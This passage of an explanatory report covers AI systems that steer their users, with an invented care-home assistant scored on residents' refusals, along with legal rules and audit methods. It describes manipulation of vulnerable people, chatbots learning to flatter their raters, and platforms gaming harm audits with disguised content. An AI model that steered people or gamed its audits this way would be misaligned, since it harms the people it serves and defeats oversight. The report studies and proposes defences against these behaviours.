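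Meta-preferences shouldn't always take priority, either. Franklin and colleagues warn against letting a weak one automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Edith may still mildly like the idea of being clean but be terrified of the shower. They also point out that some people feel their true preferences show in emotional moments rather than in calm reflection.

### Earlier and later selves

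If a system can change what someone wants, its designers have to choose which version of the person does the scoring. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a man called Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now scores each showing at −100. Once the system has drawn him in, he scores each one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 and the system shows him conspiracies three times, the totals are:

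| Whose judgment counts | First showing | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier Bob | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| The later Bob | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

Only the earlier Bob would want the system to leave him alone. Scoring him moment by moment favors turning him into a conspiracy theorist if there are at least three showings to make up for the bad start. The later Bob would approve of the change after just one showing.

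Developers implicitly choose whether a user's current or later preferences count when they use common training methods. Carroll and colleagues argue that optimizing a feed for long-term engagement resembles scoring each moment by the user's preferences at that moment, because each click comes from the user as they are at the time. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers is closer to scoring by their later preferences, which may help explain why chatbots learn to flatter their raters.

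Siding with the earlier self can keep people from changing, even though it looks safest in Bob's case. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his preferences, a system following the same rule would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would push him back toward them if he lost interest on his own. The paper also describes a therapy chatbot tuned to a user called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he was about to question them. Updating the recorded preferences from time to time might not help, because a person who is already locked in may ask for more of the same.

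The earlier self can even choose a life that the later self hates. Derek, another of the paper's characters, dreams of being a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that acted on his dream would make him a poet and keep him one.

The numbers don't determine whether the earlier or later self is right. The paper notes that the same mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence looks desirable. Bob's table would also fit a woman who dreads the bath, gets used to it with patient help and ends up enjoying it. Many people would side with her later self.

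Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. One of their proposals would allow a system to act only if every version of the person prefers the result to having no system. For Bob, that rules out any action. For Edith, it might allow the evening wash with a familiar carer, since it is hard to imagine a version of her who would object. The rule is less helpful if every version of her refuses and the rash is spreading, because doing nothing would also harm her.

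English law gives limited authority to a person's earlier wishes. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, adults in England and Wales can refuse specified medical treatment in advance, such as a ventilator. A valid refusal binds doctors if the situation arises when the person can no longer make that decision. The Act's code of practice excludes basic care, including keeping a person clean, so Edith could not have refused washing in advance.

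It is still worth asking her. Her push shows that she doesn't want this wash right now, and carers can respect that by stopping and coming back later, without needing a theory of her true self. The push is much weaker evidence about whether a system should spend months changing how she feels about washing. By the end of those months, her answer may be a result of what the system did.

### Relatives and legal proxies

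Edith's daughter may know that her mother has always bathed at night, which could explain the morning refusals better than sensor data could. She can also remember what Edith was like before the assistant arrived.

Relatives often guess wrong, though. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled studies that compared patients' treatment choices with their proxies' predictions, and found that the proxies were right about 68 percent of the time. Relatives may also have their own interests. A daughter who is embarrassed by the smell, or who fears that the home will ask her mother to leave, has a reason to want the washing done.

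The law limits what a proxy can decide. Being next of kin gives the daughter no general power over her mother's care. She can decide about washing if Edith gave her a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, or if a court appointed her a deputy with that power. Otherwise the carers decide, and they should consult her where practicable.

Whoever decides must act in Edith's *best interests*. The Act requires them to consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and to help her take part in the decision as far as she can. They must also consider whether a less restrictive approach would work. The Act doesn't specify which of these considerations takes priority when they conflict.

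The rules on force are more definite. Under the Act, *restraint* includes using or threatening force to do something that a person resists, so holding Edith's hands during a wash counts. Carers may do it only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and only in proportion to how likely and how serious that harm is. An attorney can't waive those conditions. An infected sore might meet them, but a missed slot on the schedule or a neighbor's complaint about the smell wouldn't, because the harm has to be to Edith.

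An assistant that loses a point for every refusal would treat a refusal on a morning when her skin is breaking down as the same failure as one on a morning when she is only late for breakfast.

### Regulators and the AI Act

A regulator can set binding rules for an operator that would otherwise profit from wearing people down. The European Union's AI Act does this in Article 5, where two of the prohibited practices concern steering. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

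Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people made vulnerable by their age, a disability, or a particular social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It applies only if the system materially distorts behavior and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The system doesn't have to impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so the provision is a better fit for someone like Edith.

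Breaking either rule can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has since amended the Act. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports two further prohibitions that take effect on 2 December 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery (2026), one covers systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and the amendment also postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

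The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that a system may learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, either from its training data or because such techniques earn better human feedback. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

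Edith's home is outside the EU, but a provider that sold the same assistant to a home in Dublin would have to comply. The early washes take advantage of her disability, and if she gives up resisting, they have changed her behavior. The harm threshold is harder to meet. The European Commission generally considers bruises and temporary discomfort too minor, but it says that lesser harms may count when the person is vulnerable and that effects can accumulate. Its examples include a robot that forces older people into activities against their will and seriously damages their mental health. A year of washes that frighten Edith might meet the threshold, though a single unwanted wash probably would not.

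A lot of steering will stay below that line. The prohibition may also miss a cruder approach. If the assistant told carers to hold Edith's hands, she would keep resisting, and it would be hard to argue that anyone had distorted her behavior. National rules on restraint would have to cover that case.

### Courts and the value of an objection

Courts can look closely at one person's life, and in June 2026 the UK Supreme Court made objections like Edith's more important. The case concerned *deprivation of liberty*, confinement serious enough that human rights law requires legal authorization and a way to challenge it.

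Under the court's 2014 ruling in *Cheshire West*, people who couldn't consent to their care were deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they seemed content. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that the court has now overruled that test. Decision-makers must weigh all the circumstances, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions. If people can express a view, that view usually decides the matter. People without legal capacity can still give valid consent by showing that they accept their situation, as long as they have a basic understanding of it.

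The judges argued that disregarding everyone's views because some people can't express theirs would be arbitrary and could lead to needless intrusions into private lives. That is a serious argument, and the ruling gives weight to people's objections as well as their consent. But three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*.

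The ruling also makes steering more consequential. If residents' objections help trigger an independent check, a system that teaches residents to stop objecting may also prevent that check.

The judges anticipated one version of this problem when they held that going along with care may carry less weight if a person is taking sedatives that could suppress objections, and that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. According to Kelly and colleagues, the judges also said that silence can count as agreement when someone had a realistic opportunity to object. A lawyer could argue that a resident had no such opportunity if she had learned from months of slow or irritated replies that objecting was useless. The argument would be new, since the summary mentions drugs but no software that works this way.

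Staff now have to decide which behavior counts as objecting. Guidance from Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust (2026) lists refusing care and pushing staff away as objections, so Edith's push would point toward a deprivation of liberty. It wouldn't settle the question, because she may dislike being washed but be happy living in the home. The Supreme Court took a similar view of a young woman known as MEG, whose outbursts did not cancel out signs that she was content where she lived. Social Work Today (2026) reports that providers should keep applying for authorization or go to the Court of Protection when it is unclear whether someone objects.

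But courts are slow, and they may know a person only through other people's accounts. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) describes the case of TW, who had repeatedly objected to living in her care home. Proceedings began in October 2025, and on 9 September 2026, after the Supreme Court had changed the test, the judge was still considering whether the home deprived her of her liberty. A very experienced assessor had concluded that it didn't, but had been unable to engage with TW, and a social worker's evidence gave a fuller picture.

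A carer at a bathroom door can't wait eleven months for a court to rule. The best reply is that courts don't need to hear every case, since one judgment can guide thousands of carers. Judgments can set general rules, such as what counts as an objection, but they are less useful for noticing that Edith stopped objecting in March, soon after the home changed its software.

### Where the rules conflict

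The meaning of Edith's push also depends on why someone is touching her. If a carer is washing her, the Mental Capacity Act allows proportionate force to prevent harm. If a researcher is fitting a sensor to her wrist, the Act requires the researcher to stop when she appears to object, unless fitting it is meant to protect her from harm or reduce pain or discomfort. If she indicates in any way that she wants to leave the study, the researchers must withdraw her without delay. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, also calls on doctors to respect dissent from people who can't consent.

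The difference is sensible because research mainly benefits other people, so Edith has no duty to put up with it, whereas a wash is for her own good. But an assistant that tries different approaches on residents and keeps the ones that work is doing something very like an experiment. A university that ran it as a study would have to stop including Edith if she refused, while a company that sells it as a care product may not have to.

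By contrast, Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states should stop making decisions in people's "best interests". When nobody can establish what a person wants, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

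That conflicts directly with the Mental Capacity Act. Britain ratified the convention in 2009, but Parliament has not made it part of domestic law, so an English carer has to follow the Act. Some governments also reject the committee's reading. Even if England adopted it, carers would still face Bob's problem, because they would have to interpret the wishes of a woman whose lifelong will was to be clean but whose preference this morning is to be left alone.

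Someone who is found not to be deprived of liberty still has other rights. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports on a case about twin sisters in which a judge considered what the separate right to private life requires in that situation. That right may matter more to Edith than the law on confinement, since washing her by force intrudes on her privacy wherever she lives.

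### A body of affected people

These rules leave many decisions open, and the people who live with a system could help make them. A care home, or a group of homes using the same software, could bring together residents, relatives and care workers, give them evidence and time to consider it, and let them decide which behaviors the software may count as disruptions. They would know things that a judge or a software company might not, such as how it feels to be undressed by someone new every week.

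There is some precedent for giving the public a say in how an AI system behaves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained a model on the result. But the participants were a sample of the general public, not people who depended on the system for their care.

Edith probably couldn't follow such a discussion, and the residents who could are least like her. A majority who never mind being washed might vote to count refusals as a nuisance. The operator could also control the result by choosing the members or the questions.

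People with dementia do take part in public life, though. The Scottish Dementia Working Group, whose members all have a diagnosis, has campaigned since 2002. People in the early stages could say now what they may be unable to say later, although they too are earlier selves speaking for later ones. The body could also set a general rule without judging Edith's case, for instance that two refusals end the attempt unless a nurse records a health reason for continuing. The law would still protect her from a majority that wanted something worse.

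### Options for procedure

None of the five should decide alone what counts as a disruption, so it makes sense to divide the work. The operator could propose the score, a body of affected people could amend it, and a regulator could set limits that neither may cross. Relatives would help interpret a refusal, and the resident could still stop what is happening to her at that moment, except in the narrow cases where the law allows force.

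A published list of penalties would make this easier. It would name each behavior that lowers the score, its weight, and who chose to include it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms already have to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. For the home, the list might include "refused wash, minus one point", and Edith's daughter could ask why. The list would reveal the assistant's incentive but not its methods, so nobody could tell from it whether the assistant had discovered the evening wash or the sleeping tablet.

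A right to contest the list has to work for people who can't fill in a form. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, even if it didn't affect them. A home could similarly let relatives, staff and independent advocates challenge an entry, and it could suspend the penalty while someone reviews the entry. Complaints about the system should never lower its score, because that would reward the system for discouraging them.

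The strictest option is to bar the software from trying to reduce certain behaviors at all. These would probably include calling for help, refusing touch, reporting abuse, asking to leave and contacting someone outside. Staff could still respond to whatever caused these behaviors, but the software would not be rewarded for making them less common.

Deleting the penalty isn't enough. Suppose the assistant earns a point for each completed wash and loses nothing for refusals. If two of ten residents refuse, it scores 8, and it can reach 10 by pressuring those two until they agree. The home could instead award the point for a proper offer, whatever the resident answers. The assistant would then have no incentive to pressure anyone, but it would also have none to find out that Edith would accept a wash in the evening. Adding a bonus for healthy skin would again reward washing her while she is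 half asleep. The home would have to leave it to staff to find out what residents will accept, or forbid particular methods, such as scheduling a wash for when a sedative has taken effect.

The categories also need narrow limits. A resident who hits another resident is resisting something too, and a home has to be able to reduce the hitting. Sometimes Edith's rash will be bad enough that a wash can't wait. A named nurse should make that decision and write down the reason, and the home's records should still show that Edith refused.

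## How steering can be detected and audited

Edith's daughter could learn from a published list of penalties what lowers the assistant's score, but not what the assistant does to her mother. To show that a system is steering users, an auditor has to establish that it changed people and that the change improved its score. How much an auditor can establish depends mostly on access. Anyone can open a test account, but only the company can withhold a new feature from some users for a year.

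### Test accounts and donated data

An auditor with no special access can create fake accounts. Each account follows a script, such as lingering on every sad video, and the auditor records what appears in its feed. If two sets of accounts follow the same script except for one habit, that habit probably caused any consistent difference between their feeds.

Amnesty International has used this method on TikTok. Dittmer, who writes for Amnesty, reports in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour.

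Test accounts run by scripts can show what a feed offers but not whether it changes anyone, because a script has no tastes or moods. They can also exaggerate how much of one kind of content a feed would show a real person, who might get bored after ten sad videos. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which setup choices such as session length altered an audit's conclusions.

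Auditors learn more from test accounts when they are looking for attempts to prevent a disruption. They can script a user to say goodbye to a companion app a thousand times and count how often the app tries to keep the conversation going, though this doesn't measure how many real people stay.

Real users can donate their data to researchers. European data protection law lets people obtain a copy of what a company holds on them, and these records may go back years before the audit began. Savvas Zannettou and colleagues collected data on 9.2 million recommended videos from 347 TikTok users this way, and found that daily use grew the longer people had been on the app.

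That growth could mean that the feed had changed people's habits, that it had learned their tastes, or that people who lost interest had left without donating their data. Donated data can show such a pattern but can't establish its cause without a comparison group.

### Experiments in the browser

A browser extension can create a comparison group without the platform's cooperation, because it changes what volunteers see after the page has reached their computers. The researchers who reranked hostile posts on X used one. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used another to measure the influence of search engines.

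They were measuring *performative power*, which Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define as the most that a company could change its users, on average, through the actions open to it:

P = supₐ (1/N) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), zₐ(u))]

Here *a* is an action the company could take, such as changing its ranking, and N is the number of users. The data for user *u* are z(u) under the current system and zₐ(u) under the action. dist measures how far apart these are, E is the average over chance, and sup is the largest result over all the actions.

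Suppose two users each watch 60 minutes of political video a week. One possible change to the company's feed would raise the first user's viewing to 70 minutes and leave the second's at 60, an average change of 5 minutes. Another would lower the first user's viewing to 40 minutes and raise the second's to 80, an average change of 20 minutes. If these are the company's only options, its performative power is 20 minutes, the larger of the two averages, even though the second option would keep total viewing at 120 minutes.

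An auditor can't try every action a company could take, but the effect of any one of them gives a lower limit on the company's power. Hardt and colleagues took one such effect from a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. For every 10,000 times an ad appeared, showing it in the top slot instead of the second brought about 48 extra clicks on top of 233, an increase of 21 percent. The calculation assumes that the ads one person sees don't affect what someone else clicks on.

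Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran their own experiment with a browser extension called Powermeter. Whenever a volunteer searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the results for about 40 milliseconds while it chose an arrangement at random. Some arrangements left the page unchanged, some swapped two results, and some hid the ads or shopping boxes. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99 percent of them on Google.

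| Change to Google's top result | Effect on its clicks |
|---|---|
| Moved to second place | Fell from 43 to 24 percent of searches, a loss of about 44 percent |
| Moved to third place | Lost more than half |
| Moved to second place, with ads and shopping boxes added | Lost 66 percent |

The figure in the bottom row comes from the 3.2 percent of cases in which Google would normally have shown a shopping box.

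Whichever result the extension put first tended to get the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues infer that all the rankings they tried were close to performatively stable, so a search engine that checked its ranking against recent clicks could find support for several orders. But Google's own top choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were put first, which suggests that Google's ranking also reflects relevance.

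The researchers recruited the volunteers personally, so the sample doesn't represent search users in general. Powermeter also worked only in Chrome, and it could rearrange or hide what Google sent but not add anything. Larger changes might reveal more, but users notice when results get worse, which is why an experiment on Bing in the European Commission's investigation of Google Shopping ended after a week.

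### Why power to steer is not proof of steering

Performative power covers everything a company could do, including things it has never tried. Powermeter showed that moving a result down the page reduces its clicks, but not that Google had moved results for its own benefit. In the Google Shopping case, the European Commission had separate evidence that Google had demoted rival shopping services and displayed its own prominently. The Commission fined Google's owner €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

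Changing the order of links may affect what a person clicks without having a lasting effect on them. The Powermeter analysis assumes that the order of results in one search has no effect on how people behave in the next. This is reasonable for small, occasional swaps, but it means the experiment couldn't have detected a lasting change in anyone's habits. A study of steering would have to show the same people the same arrangement for weeks and then measure what they do when it ends.

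The effect on the score is a separate question, as the political videos show, and so is harm. Hardt and colleagues treat power as a "potential for harm to users" that regulators can use to decide where to look, but they say that showing that power leads to harm takes additional arguments.

Low performative power is more conclusive. Hardt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the error, the gain from steering can't exceed a fixed multiple of performative power, so a company that can barely change its users' behavior has little to gain from trying. But an experiment on one action gives only a lower limit on power. A small measured effect therefore doesn't rule out steering either, because the company may have a more effective action that nobody tested.

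In one market model, a firm's power to steer users falls as they gain better alternatives, and it drops to zero when two firms offer identical services. Personalization increases that power. Both factors would increase a provider's power over a care-home resident who has a personalized assistant and nowhere else to live.

### Holdout groups

With the company's cooperation, an auditor can run much longer experiments using a *holdout group*, a set of users whom the company keeps off a new system or feature, sometimes for years. Because these users are chosen at random, later differences between them and everyone else are probably due to the change.

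Auditors can also use holdouts to separate learning from steering. They test the new model on data from people who have used it and on data from the holdout group, who haven't. The difference between the two errors estimates the steering term from the performative prediction equation. For the model that always predicted a 90 percent chance of a click, that difference would be −0.32. The company could then give both groups the same feed for a few weeks to find out whether the change in people lasts.

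Comparing users with a holdout group works less well when users affect each other. If a new feed makes people post angrier messages, members of the holdout group will read those messages too, and the measured difference will be too small. Some people will also quit, so an auditor should compare everyone the company originally assigned to each group, including those who left. Otherwise, a system that drives out its unhappiest users will seem to have made people happier.

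Withholding protections from a control group also raises an ethical problem. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, about a control group of roughly 10 percent of users. TikTok had not given this group design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One member, 16-year-old Chase Nasca, died by suicide in February 2022 after his feed had shown him one video after another about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026.

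None of this shows that the changes would have saved him, and a company can't find out whether a protection works without comparing users who have it with users who don't. But it can keep the group without the protection small, leave children out of it, and end the experiment as soon as the protection proves useful. Auditors looking for steering would more often want to withhold features that increase use, which is easier to defend than withholding a protection.

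### Objectives, logs and tests before release

An auditor with internal access to the company can read the system's objective, which is the most direct way to find out whether the system is penalized when people leave, complain or refuse. The objective can show an incentive to steer people, but not whether the system has learned to act on it. An incomplete disclosure, such as code without the weights, reveals even less.

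Auditors may learn more from the records of past A/B tests than from the code. The records can show which versions the company kept, which metric decided each choice, and how the other metrics changed. A team that repeatedly chose versions with more minutes of use and lower satisfaction would need to explain those choices, even if nobody on the team intended to change users.

Logs of ordinary use are harder to interpret. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss research on using such logs to estimate the effect of predictions. This is possible only if the company recorded its predictions along with what users did, and it helps if the predictions were partly random. If a system always makes the same prediction about the same kind of person, an auditor may not be able to tell from the log whether people clicked because of who they are or because of the prediction.

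Testing before release requires the most access, because the auditor needs the system itself and time to test it. Methods include the unit tests for hidden incentives and forecasts that compare a new feed with safe shifts. For a chatbot, testers can run the same conversation many times and vary only how gullible the simulated user seems. These tests can catch a problem before it affects anyone, but they depend on simulated users reacting as real ones would. A narrow set of test users could also miss a chatbot that behaves badly with only one person in fifty. The results apply only to the version tested, so the auditor has to repeat the tests when the company changes its training method.

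### An audit of the call bell

The invented care home is easier to audit than TikTok because its residents are all in one building, where someone can check on them in person. Bell calls fall equally under both versions of its assistant, but the share of the residents' 150 daily needs that goes unmet falls from 20 percent to 7 percent under Version A and rises to 53 percent under Version B. An audit therefore has to measure unmet needs without relying on the bell.

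The auditors would randomly choose some wings to use the assistant while the others carry on as before. They would randomize by wing because residents of a wing share staff, and a carer who gets used to waiting for the assistant's instructions would probably change how they treat everyone on the wing. The trial should last long enough for residents to give up ringing, perhaps three months.

Independent staff then check a few residents in each wing every 15 minutes, day and night, whether or not anyone has called. They write down each need they find, such as a wet bed, thirst or pain. If the home's own staff haven't dealt with it by the next round, the checker records it as unmet and gets help. For anything urgent, the checker gets help at once instead of waiting for the next round. The people who decide what counts as a disruption should also decide in advance what counts as a need.

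The number of needs to record depends on the difference the audit has to detect. The usual formula for comparing two shares, p₁ and p₂, is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 7.85 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the standard 5 percent significance level. Distinguishing 20 percent from 7 percent takes about 98 needs in each group, while distinguishing 20 percent from 53 percent takes 29.

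These numbers are too low, because needs on the same wing aren't independent. One excellent nurse can keep the unmet share down for everybody there. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of needs recorded per wing and ρ is how alike needs on the same wing are, from 0 to 1. Assuming ρ is 0.05 and the checkers record 50 needs per wing, the multiplier is 3.45. Each group must then include about 338 needs, or seven wings. An eighth wing in each group would allow for the extra uncertainty of having so few wings.

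The audit would then cover 16 wings and record 800 needs. If the home has 30 residents, each has about five needs a day, so a checker following five residents would find about 25 a day and reach the 50 required per wing in two days and nights. Few homes have 16 wings, so the audit would have to cover several homes that use the same software. Watching each wing for longer would help little, because recording 500 needs per wing instead of 50 would only reduce the number of wings required per group from seven to six.

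Fewer wings would be enough to detect the damage from Version B, but the audit should include enough wings to identify Version A too. Otherwise, a home might remove an assistant that was helping.

A high share of unmet needs would show that the assistant was harming residents, but not that it had changed them, since it might be sending staff to the wrong rooms. To test for steering, the checkers should also record how often residents ring when they have an unmet need. At the end of the trial, the homes could switch the assistant off and give every wing the same care for two weeks. If residents from the assistant's wings still ring less often than other residents when they need something, the assistant has changed their behavior in a way that improves its score.

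The audit also needs a measure of dissent that the system is not scored on. Checkers could note when a resident pushes someone away, refuses help or asks for the assistant to be turned off, and an advocate from outside the home could talk to any resident who is willing. None of this information should reach the software or the people who adjust it, because reducing recorded dissent would then become another target. A rise in dissent could be a good sign if residents have found that someone listens, but a fall would be alarming if unmet needs were rising at the same time.

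Such an audit could underestimate the assistant's effect in two ways. Staff who know they are being watched will probably respond faster, so the visits should be unannounced. Carers who work on several wings may also spread one wing's habits to another.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

No law requires an audit like this for a care home's assistant. The closest existing law is the EU's Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

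- Article 34 requires them to assess the serious risks that their services create, including risks to minors and to people's mental well-being. They must do this every year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
- Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find.
- Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit every year.
- Article 40 lets regulators demand data and an explanation of how a recommender system works. Approved researchers can request internal data to study the risks, and a wider group of researchers can use data that is already public.

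Data access matters most for detecting steering, since outsiders could in principle use it to get the results of a company's own experiments. But it has been slow to work. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data. Two months later, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for similar obstacles to researchers.

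The first independent audits covered August 2023 to June 2024. Solarova and colleagues examined four of the published reports. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, while KPMG audited TikTok. One duty they checked is relevant to steering because it requires platforms to let users change how a feed chooses what to recommend.

On YouTube, the auditors changed the settings, compared the recommendations before and after, and concluded that the settings influenced them. Solarova and colleagues point out that the auditors did not say how large the influence was. On Facebook and Instagram, the auditors confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach. Their reports on these two platforms are nearly identical, even though the platforms differ.

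KPMG was more candid about TikTok. It could not determine whether the settings had worked properly throughout the period because it "could not obtain sufficient evidence" about every change TikTok had made to its recommenders. TikTok got a negative conclusion on this point, while the other platforms got positive ones on evidence that was not obviously better. An auditor who admits the limits of the evidence can therefore make the client paying for the audit look worse than its competitors.

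The reports on minors have similar gaps. The law bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows with reasonable certainty that a user is under 18. YouTube's auditors said they had validated its sorting of adults and minors "with reasonable accuracy" but gave no figures. Meta's auditors accepted a user's stated age as enough for reasonable certainty.

The auditors used a general assurance standard rooted in financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. A recommender that retrains on new data may not stay that consistent. Relying on a platform's explanations of its own system can also be risky. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

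They propose adding tests with simulated users, repeated over time. This would be better than checking that a button exists, but it would have the same weaknesses as test accounts. They saw only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may describe better methods, and later audits may have improved.

### The Commission's cases against TikTok

The European Commission can also run its own investigations. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok. The February set concerned addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalized recommender, and the July set concerned the protection of minors (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

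The November findings are the most relevant to steering. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (2026) explains that the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed this risk or done enough to reduce it. Martin reports that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system.

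Investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because they were concerned with repetition rather than any single video. One official said the investigators hadn't really needed the exact algorithm.

In tests of ways to change what the feed shows, TikTok's own technique for varying it was ineffective, refreshing it helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The last result is especially informative because the button is the clearest way for users to object to what they are shown.

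TikTok told the legal news service MLex that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how the platform works. It said it gives users direct control over what they see. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides, and as of mid-November 2026 it had not yet responded formally. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual revenue.

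The public evidence doesn't establish that TikTok's feed steers users. A feed that shows sad videos to someone who lingers on them may be learning a taste that person already had, which can be just as harmful as steering. To prove steering, the Commission would have to show that the feed made people linger on such videos more than they otherwise would, and that this raised TikTok's score. Articles 34 and 35 don't require that proof, because they are about whether a company took a risk seriously. Regulators can therefore act on both harmful learning and steering.

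The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch. That would make it harder for TikTok to profit from habits that users don't endorse, although the feed can also change what users say they want.

Dittmer objects that the law works slowly and leaves regulators to prove a violation, starting from risk reports that the platforms write themselves. She would prefer binding design standards that companies must prove they meet. In September 2026, the Commission proposed a law for children that would stop platforms from choosing recommendations based solely on engagement. Officials said the TikTok investigation had inspired this rule.

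### Gaming the audit

Officials wouldn't describe their test methods in detail because platforms could use the information to game the tests. But this secrecy also makes it hard for anyone else to check or repeat the work. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) ask whether an auditor could publish the method and still get a trustworthy result.

Suppose a regulator uses software to score each recommended item from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and sets a limit on the average score. A platform can meet the limit by recommending less harmful material. It can also pick a different caption, thumbnail or paraphrase that gets a lower score, even though people see essentially the same thing.

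Burnat and Davidson propose a remedy called the *semantic envelope*, in which the auditor groups versions with the same meaning and gives every version the highest score in its group. If "I hate women" scores 0.95 and a rewording scores 0.15, both count as 0.95, so the platform gains nothing by swapping one for the other. They prove that, of all the rules that give equivalent versions the same score and never lower a score, this one raises scores the least.

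The test used an invented catalog of four harmless items and three harmful ones. Each harmful item had an original and a disguised version. A simulated platform chose the most engaging mix within the limit.

| Limit on the average score | Harmful share when each version has its own score | Harmful share under the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% |

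With separate scores, the platform could pass the strictest of these limits while recommending nothing but harmful content.

The envelope also supports a guarantee, or *certificate*, that holds whatever mix the platform chooses:

true harmful share ≤ (measured score ÷ α) + labeling error

Here α is the top score of the harmful group that the software recognizes least well. In the example it is 0.85, so a platform that meets a limit of 0.20 has a harmful share of at most 0.20 ÷ 0.85, or 23.5 percent, if the labels are correct. The simulated platform's actual share was well below that. If the software gave some harmful group a top score of only 0.05, the same calculation would give a maximum share of 400 percent, which guarantees nothing. Burnat and Davidson recommend leaving such groups out of the certificate and reporting them separately as uncertified.

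A low average rate of labeling errors doesn't protect an audit, because the platform can choose which items it recommends. If the auditor has mislabeled one harmful version in a hundred as harmless, the platform can recommend that version repeatedly. The auditor therefore has to check each version individually, which is feasible for ten invented items but a great deal of work for a real platform.

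The proposal also covers only one way of cheating. Burnat and Davidson don't consider platforms that invent new versions outside the published list or lobby for a weaker protocol, and their tests didn't use a real platform. The certificate covers what a platform shows people, so it wouldn't detect a change in the people themselves.

The same approach could still protect part of the call-bell audit. If the auditors counted only button presses, an assistant could improve the count by getting residents to shout down the corridor instead. Grouping every way of asking for help, and counting any of them as a call, would prevent this. The count would miss residents who have stopped asking, so the audit would still need staff to check on everyone.
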